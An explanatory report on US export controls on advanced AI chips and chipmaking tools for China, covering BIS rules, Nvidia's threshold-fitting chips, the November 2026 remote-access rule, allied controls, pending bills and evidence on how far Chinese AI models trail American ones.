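The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls on chips. It started in October 2022 with finished chips and chipmaking tools, added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024 and extended the controls to rented chips in November 2026. Different parts of American law cover an H200 waiting in Hong Kong, a B300 rented in Johor and a TSMC die inside a Huawei chip.

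| Target | What needs a licence | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | AI chips above set performance limits, and servers that contain them | October 2022, October 2023 |
| Chipmaking tools | Machines and technical help for factories that make advanced chips | October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 |
| Memory | HBM | December 2024 |
| Remote use | Chips for foreign data centres that rent out large amounts of compute to Chinese companies | November 2026 |

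### Licences, the Entity List and foreign-made goods

The controls are licence requirements, not outright bans. A company that wants to export a controlled item applies to BIS, which decides under a published review policy. BIS refuses almost every application under a "presumption of denial", but may approve many under case-by-case review. The government can therefore let more chips into China by relaxing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled items, as it did with the H200.

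Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 advanced AI chips needed a licence if they were going to any of about 40 countries, or to a recipient anywhere if it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Companies can also need a licence to pass on a chip after its first sale, such as when a Malaysian company sends a server on to China (a "reexport") or hands it to another user in Malaysia (which may be an "in-country transfer").

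The Entity List names companies that cannot receive goods subject to American export controls without a licence. Huawei has been on it since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024) reports that BIS added 140 names in December 2024. On 23 November 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies. The list works better against a company like SMIC, which cannot move its factories, than against a trader, who can register a company under a new name.

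The foreign direct product rule extends American law to goods that other countries make with American technology. TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan but uses American machines and design software, so it needs an American licence to sell a Chinese company an AI chip above the performance limits, or to make advanced chips for Huawei, even if no part of the chip has ever been in the United States. An older test exempts foreign products if American parts make up only a small share of their value, but the foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American parts. Foreign chipmakers have a strong reason to comply, since most of them could not run their factories without American tools.

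### Total processing performance and the chips Nvidia built to fit

BIS sets these limits in total processing performance (TPP), which the Institute for Progress also uses to define its B300-equivalents:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

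312 × 16 = 4,992

The Nvidia A100's total processing performance (TPP) is just over the limit of 4,800 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set in October 2022. TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the operation, which makes speeds at different precisions comparable. The A100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so its TPP is the same at both.

Under the October 2022 rule's second condition, a chip needed a licence only if its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second, which was exactly the speed of the A100's links. Nvidia slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second, kept the chip's computing speed the same, and sold it in China as the A800. It then did the same with the H100, which it sold as the H800.

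| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | How the rules treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | free until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | free until April 2025 |

BIS responded a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule dropped the link-speed test, so every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800. It introduced performance density instead, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. This is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimetres. Without this measure, a designer could split a powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, and connect them in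 the server. Chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 needed a licence, or at least advance notice to BIS, if their density was 1.6 or more. For chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400, the density limit was 3.2.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just under these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20 uses the same large die as the H100 (814 square millimetres) but has much less arithmetic capacity. Its total processing performance is 2,368, below the 2,400 threshold, and its performance density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold. The new rule did not limit memory speed, and Nvidia gave the chip faster memory than the original H100 had, which is why the H20 is strong at inference.

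Both redesigns show the weakness of a fixed threshold. BIS has to publish the limit, so a chip designer can make the best possible chip below it. The October 2022 and October 2023 rules each left out a feature that matters in practice, and Nvidia built a product around each gap within months.

### Chipmaking tools, memory and foundries

The October 2022 rule also required licences for tools bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping such factories without permission. A year later, BIS expanded the list of controlled tools through *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Mondaq interprets this as an attempt to bring the American list closer to new Dutch and Japanese controls.

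Chipmaking tools are harder to control by performance than chips, because a factory can use the same immersion lithography machine for both 28 nm-class and 7 nm-class chips. A rule based on the machine's intended use therefore depends on the seller knowing what the factory will do with it years later.

In December 2024 BIS added controls on memory and on tools from other countries. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two new versions of the foreign direct product rule, one for foreign-made tools going to China and one for goods going to certain factories on the Entity List. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024) describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and hindering its effort to build its own chip industry.

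The same rule requires a licence for HBM that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. All the HBM then in production exceeded this limit. Since South Korean companies make most of the world's HBM, the control would have little effect without the foreign direct product rule. Before the United States introduced the control, Chinese companies had bought the stockpile that still supplies part of Huawei's production.

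Huawei had obtained dies from TSMC through another customer, and BIS addressed this in January 2025. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that any advanced logic chip it makes is a controlled AI chip. It can overcome this presumption if a company BIS trusts confirms what the chip is, as Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) explains. Previously, a foundry could more easily accept a customer's own description of its chip.

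### The diffusion rule and its abandonment

Days before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for licensing advanced AI chips worldwide. Arnold & Porter trace it to concern that chips could reach China through countries where no licence was needed. The rule exempted 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, and set caps for most other countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Without a licence, a customer could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. The largest cloud companies could get a general authorisation if they kept at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries.

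Companies were due to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule from 15 May 2025. Shortly before then, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes the guidance BIS issued in the meantime. BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere "risks violating" American controls, presumably because foreign foundries may have made their dies without a licence. BIS also called it a warning sign if a cloud company received advanced chips to train models for Chinese customers, but did not generally require a licence for this.

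The old rule remained on the books, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. David Feith testified to the Senate in June 2026 that, as one result, foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies had bought Blackwell servers. BIS guidance at the end of May 2026 closed this gap by confirming that a subsidiary with a Chinese parent needs a licence wherever it is located. The guidance did not stop these subsidiaries from renting servers owned by others.

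### Licences for the H20 and H200

In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. The letter also covered other chips with similar memory or link speeds, which Nvidia had kept high in the H20. In July the administration reversed course and promised licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

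President Trump went further in December 2025 and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. In January 2026 BIS turned this into a general policy of case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4.8, meets both conditions, while Nvidia's B200, at 36,000 and 8, meets neither. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China, the buyer has to screen its users, and exports of a chip to China cannot exceed half the amount that American customers have received. The government also collects a 25 percent tariff on the chips when they enter the United States for testing.

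This was a large change, because the H200's TPP is 6.7 times the H20's and 3.3 times the limit of 4,800 that BIS set in 2022.

BIS had licensed nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If all had been H200s, they would have matched the compute Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 production. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region between August and October, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

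### The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, amid scrutiny of Nvidia's business with Megaspeed, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Between those dates, BIS released the replacement for the diffusion rule. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council and says it was written at their direction. Agencies rarely distance themselves from their own rules in this way, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the statement as a sign that the government was divided.

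The main new requirement concerns chips for any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. It also covers customers from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under an American arms embargo. In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

National Law Review calculates that 223 B300s would also exceed the limit, using a slightly lower TPP for that chip than the Institute for Progress does. Either way, the limit is low compared with known rentals. The cluster that Grunewald expected ByteDance and Oracle to operate in 2026 would be more than a thousand times the limit.

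Some training would still be possible. At 30 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would need about 11 weeks for a run the size of China Telecom's. A run of the frontier size described earlier (20,000 H100s for three months) would take them more than six years.

A customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading one job over several sites. BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centres", which share work or data over a network, even if they are in different countries. Customers may still be able to rent from unconnected data centres. That would be of little use for training a large model, but a company could serve different users from different sites, so the limit is stricter for training than for inference.

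The rule makes sellers responsible for knowing their customers' customers. Before shipping chips to a foreign data centre, a seller must find out how the data centre checks its own clients, including how it checks who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows about the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The checks must also cover any party for whom a client trains a model. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a non-Chinese company that rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese one.

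The duty continues after delivery. An operator whose data centre first serves European customers needs a licence if it later rents more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, because the rule counts this as a "transfer" even if the chips never move. American operators abroad are not exempt, so the requirement would apply to an Oracle data centre in Malaysia. But National Law Review points out that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips. Chinese companies can apparently still rent there unless another rule prevents it.

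The second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these five countries and can add other countries. Companies with an American parent do not need this licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on each transaction. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which other law firms' summaries leave out, perhaps because chips going there already needed licences. BIS threatens import restrictions and further licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

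The data-centre rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products, posts or videos that a user sees. The system may only rank, filter or suggest existing content, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, since TikTok depends on recommendations. The restriction on use will be hard to enforce, because the same chip can rank videos and train a language model on the same day. The operator would have to monitor which programs its customer runs as well as who the customer is.

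The rule also tightens the January 2025 controls on foundries. If a chip's designer is from China or one of the five newly added countries, a foundry now has fewer ways to show that the chip is harmless. In most such cases, BIS must have approved the designer. Some companies outside China will have the same problem, including Israeli chip designers, who according to Holland & Knight cannot qualify as "authorised" and must seek approval instead.

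#### When the rule takes effect

The rule took effect on 19 November, when the government published the text in the Federal Register, its official journal, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and several other law firms. The Korea Times incorrectly reported on 16 November that it had taken effect immediately. The 90 days reported in Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) apply to data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit. They have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Shipments already on their way on 19 November can proceed under the old rules if they arrive by 21 December, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

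#### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS claims that part of the ban on renting has applied since October 2023, when exporters began to need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now reads this phrase to include a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the compute remotely, and invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. If a court agreed, some of the clusters that Chinese companies have rented since 2023 would have been illegal from the start. Few companies seem to have understood the phrase that way. BIS itself had previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export controls, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology.

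It is also uncertain whether BIS has the power to regulate renting at all. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant this power explicitly but has passed only the House. The new rule avoids some of the problem by regulating the chips rather than the rental service. BIS probably has a strong legal case for refusing a licence for a new shipment, since the chips would physically leave the country. Its case looks weaker for chips already installed abroad whose use has not changed, and WilmerHale could not identify the prohibition that a licence for these data centres would lift.

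### Allied controls

ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan make tools that American companies cannot easily replace, and both countries' governments introduced their own export controls in 2023. The Dutch government requires licences for ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines and extended the requirement to two older models in 2024. Japan requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* (2026) attributes the repeated Dutch restrictions to years of American pressure. The United States rewarded this cooperation in December 2024 by exempting Dutch and Japanese tools from its new foreign direct product rule for equipment.

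South Korea's position is different because its main contribution is memory. The American rule of December 2024 covers HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix directly, so the United States did not need a parallel Korean law. The equipment rule also gave South Korean toolmakers no exemption. Samsung and SK Hynix have large factories in China, and since the end of 2025 they have needed annual American approval to bring in controlled tools.

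The MATCH Act, a pending bill on chipmaking tools, would put much more pressure on these governments by giving them 150 days to bring their controls into line with American ones, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). After that, Washington would apply its own controls to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill goes "far, far too far" and could end ASML's business in China, as Quell reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026). In June, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and AI supply chains, the same week it lobbied against the bill, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*.

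The Dutch object partly because of sovereignty and partly because of money. China provided a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, but the company expects that share to fall to about 20 percent in 2026. ASML's finance chief has estimated that a complete ban on servicing its machines in China would reduce the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

### Bills before Congress

The MATCH Act is one of three bills that Congress is likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill. The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent the three bills needed, agreed on 3 December, according to Eastland. Both chambers still have to vote on the final package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, and the three bills have survived the stage at which the White House usually lobbies for changes.

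The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a bill to let Congress review individual export licences. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January, by 42 votes to 2, would have given Congress 30 days to block certain exports (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The bill has since become much stricter. Eastland reports that it would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. The two accounts may be based on different drafts.

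The White House added provisions to the bill that cover Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). These would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and make the policy harder to reverse, since a future administration could withdraw a BIS rule but not an act of Congress. H200 sales likewise depended on a change in review policy that BIS could make by itself.

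Earlier versions of the MATCH Act banned ASML and other companies from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators have softened the bill to require American permission instead. The change could matter because Chinese memory companies have bought enough DUV machines for about three years of expansion, IO+ reports. A ban on new sales would therefore take years to have its full effect, whereas a lack of maintenance would affect factories within 12 to 18 months. How strict the bill is in practice will depend on how many service licences BIS grants.

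### Checking where chips are

The third bill, the Chip Security Act, is meant to make smuggling easier to detect. It would make BIS require a security mechanism that can show whether advanced chips abroad have been diverted. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 allows a year for this and lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, which could involve software, hardware or inspections.

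One possible way to check a chip's location is to time a signal's trip to the chip and back. A trusted server in Singapore sends a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other device has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. Network delays can make the chip look further away than it is, but only a stolen key can make it look closer. The method therefore works well for proving that a chip is where it should be, but less well for finding a missing chip, because a smuggler can disconnect it.

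Inspections can find missing chips only if the owner cannot prepare for them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the bill for requiring only "periodic" audits, since an owner who knows the date could borrow or move equipment beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sensible, and the Commerce Department could solve the problem by making the audits random.

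Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some of its cloud customers outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of chips for government audits. Eastland describes these customers as "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Megaspeed was a neocloud, so the requirement addresses a real weakness. But it does not cover every foreign buyer, and it works only if customers keep running the software.

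Location checks also don't detect or prevent remote access. A chip that correctly reports its location in Johor may be training a model for a company in Beijing, and only the data centre's customer records would show this.

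## What the export controls have achieved

Whether the export controls have worked depends on what they were supposed to do. The aim could be to leave China with less compute, to make Chinese models weaker, or to slow China's progress towards making its own chips. These goals can conflict. Keeping Nvidia's chips out of China immediately reduces Chinese compute, but it may also give Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had.

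### Less compute

The controls have almost certainly kept China from getting a lot of compute. By the end of 2025, Chinese buyers had obtained about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from foreign chipmakers, counting both legal imports and smuggling. That is about 6 percent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. Nobody knows how many they would have bought without the controls, but if they had bought a fifth of the total, they would have obtained about 4 million.

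The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The ChinaTalk and King counts for the end of 2025 imply only six to eight times as much, depending on whether rented chips count as Chinese. Faster American growth in 2026 explains some of the difference, but probably not all.

Chinese companies also say they are short of chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, the Hindustan Times reports. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said his company's compute shortage could get worse over the next two years. These statements are fairly credible because executives don't like giving investors bad news, although a chip shortage is also a convenient excuse for a late model. The evidence for DeepSeek is less direct. According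 to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the company is training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, despite its earlier failure with Ascends. It would have less reason to try again if it had all the Nvidia chips it wanted, though it may also be under pressure from the government.

Lau and Wu mostly described effects they expect from the November rule on foreign data centres. The rule does not apply to existing data centres until February 2027, so most of the loss is still to come. It could be large. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The loss will depend on enforcement. A consultant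 quoted by the Hindustan Times thinks middlemen may be able to rent capacity for Chinese customers in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

The largest companies can cope with a shortage for longer than smaller developers can. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best Chinese ones. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are unprofitable and need to keep releasing new models to attract investors, so a long delay could put them out of business.

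American policy does not explain the whole shortage, because Beijing has kept out H200s that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

### How many months Chinese models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months, by testing a Chinese model and comparing its release date with that of an American model that performed about as well. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI.

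The US government has its own tests, run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used a statistical method that psychologists developed for school exams. The method gives each model a level of ability, θ, and each task a level of difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))

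CAISI then converts ability into points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it 93 percent of the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

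Two months later the gap was smaller. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both Chinese models on cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

| Tester and subject | Chinese model | Comparable American model | Gap |
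|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

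AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. This slightly understates how far behind DeepSeek is. In the simulated network attack, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cyber even when it came out.

AISI also warned that its results did not show whether Chinese developers could match the big jump in cyber ability that American models made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did not match it. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) asked Kimi K3 to write attacks for 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome of such an attack is that the attacker can run their own code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi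 K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Kimi K3 looked much stronger in general rankings. It ranked third in the world in July on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis but had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The gap with US models tends to be smallest just after a strong Chinese release, so a single ranking can be misleading.

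A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed closed models, which are mostly American, by only four months on average since January 2026. But the average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an improvement that took OpenAI about eight months. When American models improve in sudden jumps, a Chinese model can match the best score from four months ago and still be far behind today's.

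Some reports describe a much narrower gap. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 3 percent, based on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. But the percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the test is. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

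Developers can also prepare for public tests. In the results DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro was about level with American models released only two months earlier. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, many laboratories buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind, and good scores help listed Chinese companies' share prices. CAISI's figures deserve more weight because it committed to its tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were not public. CAISI is an American government body judging Chinese competitors, but the British results do not suggest that it exaggerates the gap.

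The best estimate for 2026 is therefore that Chinese models trail American ones by about six to eight months in general ability. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap could grow to nine months because of the export controls and American measures against copying.

### Why the gap in chips is larger

If the United States has many times China's compute, a gap of six to eight months seems small. Part of the reason is that each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the last. Suppose that American developers increase their effective compute, meaning chips and better methods combined, tenfold every year. A country with a sixteenth of their compute would then be

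log₁₀(16) ≈ 1.2 years

behind, or about 14 months. The growth rate is only an assumption, but it shows how a huge difference in chips can turn into a modest delay.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about a sixteenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, according to rough estimates by Epoch AI. Moonshot's model came out in November 2025 and performed about as well as o4-mini, which OpenAI had released nearly seven months earlier.

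Chinese developers have worked hard on efficiency because they lack chips. The US House Select Committee on the CCP, which favours much stricter controls, says DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot have concentrated on lighter models that need less compute. These models are cheap to use. At list prices, one of AISI's long cyber tests cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute because a company can sell at a loss, but a difference this large probably reflects some real savings.

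#### Distillation

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This reduces the trial and error needed in training. If the developer's own model solves a difficult programming problem once in 100 attempts, the developer has to generate and check about 100 attempts to get one good training example. A stronger model that succeeds half the time provides one after about two attempts. The stronger model also runs on its owner's chips, so distillation is in effect another way to use American compute.

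On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted distillation activities", according to The Korea Times. The House committee calls this distillation industrial-scale fraud, though it concedes that existing law does not clearly cover everything it describes as stealing. Export controls on chips cannot prevent distillation, so American developers have to prevent it themselves by detecting suspicious customers and blocking their accounts.

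ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States in AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow American ones closely. The estimate covers distillation as well as other advantages of following. Chinese developers can copy methods that Americans have already shown to work, buy the same training exercises more cheaply, hire people who have worked in the United States, or benefit from espionage. The estimate is rough because nobody has seen Chinese developers work without American models to follow.

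Distillation seems to be the easiest of these sources of help to cut off. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) singles it out because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and American companies can act against it. Distillation also has limits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it may explain Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks. That would make sense if American models refused to answer questions about cyberattacks, since a developer can only copy the answers it gets.

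#### Chips abroad, and where a shortage shows first

The chip gap is smaller than it looks if you count only the chips in China, because Chinese companies also use data centres abroad. According to the House committee, ByteDance was reportedly using about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. These would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, more than 100 times the limit in the November rule.

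A developer that is short of chips will usually protect its most important training run and save compute elsewhere, which it can do because that run uses a small part of the total. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent in late 2026. The share for post-training, when developers refine the model, rose from 5 to 55 percent. A Chinese company could therefore do a similar pretraining run with far fewer chips in total, but it would have less compute left for refining the model, trying out ideas and serving customers.

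Customers quickly notice a compute shortage through slow answers or limits on use. The shortage also means fewer experiments, which does more damage in the long run but takes longer to show. Qian reports that Chinese researchers are less free to try new ideas because they lack compute. An idea that a laboratory doesn't test this year cannot improve next year's model, so today's benchmark scores probably understate the effect of the controls.

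The November rule may affect training first, because Chinese companies had used the large foreign clusters mainly for training and had used many domestic chips to serve users. Lau's warning was about training. One founder told The Straits Times that companies building applications on existing models have hardly noticed the rule, since very few of them train their own.

### Do the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

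Jensen Huang is a vocal opponent of strict chip controls, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) notes. He argues that the controls give China's market to Nvidia's Chinese competitors. When a company like Alibaba cannot buy Nvidia chips, it has to buy Huawei's or develop its own. The Chinese chipmaker then earns money for research, learns from its customers' complaints, and gains programmers who write software for its chips. After a few years, those customers may not want to go back to Nvidia.

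There is some support in China for the view that the controls help domestic chipmakers. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, was quoted in The Straits Times calling the new restrictions "a huge boost" for domestic chips. He had also written a widely shared post about the "darkest hour" of Chinese AI models, so he was not trying to make the restrictions look harmless. Tencent and Alibaba have told investors that Chinese developers will increasingly have to rely on domestic chips.

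Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. The House Select Committee on the CCP traces the goal to the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 and the national AI strategy of 2017. It also quotes Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association as saying that China imports chips "to catch up better". If Beijing will replace Nvidia as soon as it can, selling China more chips now will not keep the market open for long. But companies don't necessarily follow official goals. Alibaba, for example, had little commercial reason to put up with Huawei's software while it could legally buy better chips from Nvidia.

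They also argue that supply, not demand, limits Chinese chipmakers. Huawei already cannot make enough chips for its customers, because it lacks high-bandwidth memory and depends on SMIC's limited number of machines. More customers may let Huawei charge more, but they don't make CXMT's high-bandwidth memory work. This is the stronger reply for the next year or two. Over a longer period, higher profits can pay for better factories, which makes Huang's argument more convincing. It is most convincing for software, which improves as more people use it and doesn't need lithography machines.

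Controls on chipmaking tools have the clearest effect on Chinese output. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, and China still cannot make 5 nm chips in large numbers. The controls on other tools came later and had more gaps. According to the House committee, China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, as Chinese factories bought the machines they were still allowed to buy. Tool controls also create a protected market for Chinese toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC, because a factory that can no longer buy the best foreign machine has a good reason to try a Chinese one. These toolmakers are still behind in most of the equipment needed for the most advanced chips, so the controls have probably slowed China's progress toward self-sufficiency so far. They may slow it less in the 2030s.

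### Why the market shares differ

People on both sides of the debate cite the growing market share of Chinese chips. Some forecasts put that share near 90 percent in 2026 and others in 2028, partly because they cover different markets. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) gives TrendForce's figures for AI servers, and *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (TrendForce, 2026) gives its forecast for high-end chips.

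| Source | What the share covers | 2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | AI processors | 40% | nearly 90% in 2028 |
| TrendForce, June 2026 | AI servers with chips from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei | 46% | 56% in 2026 |
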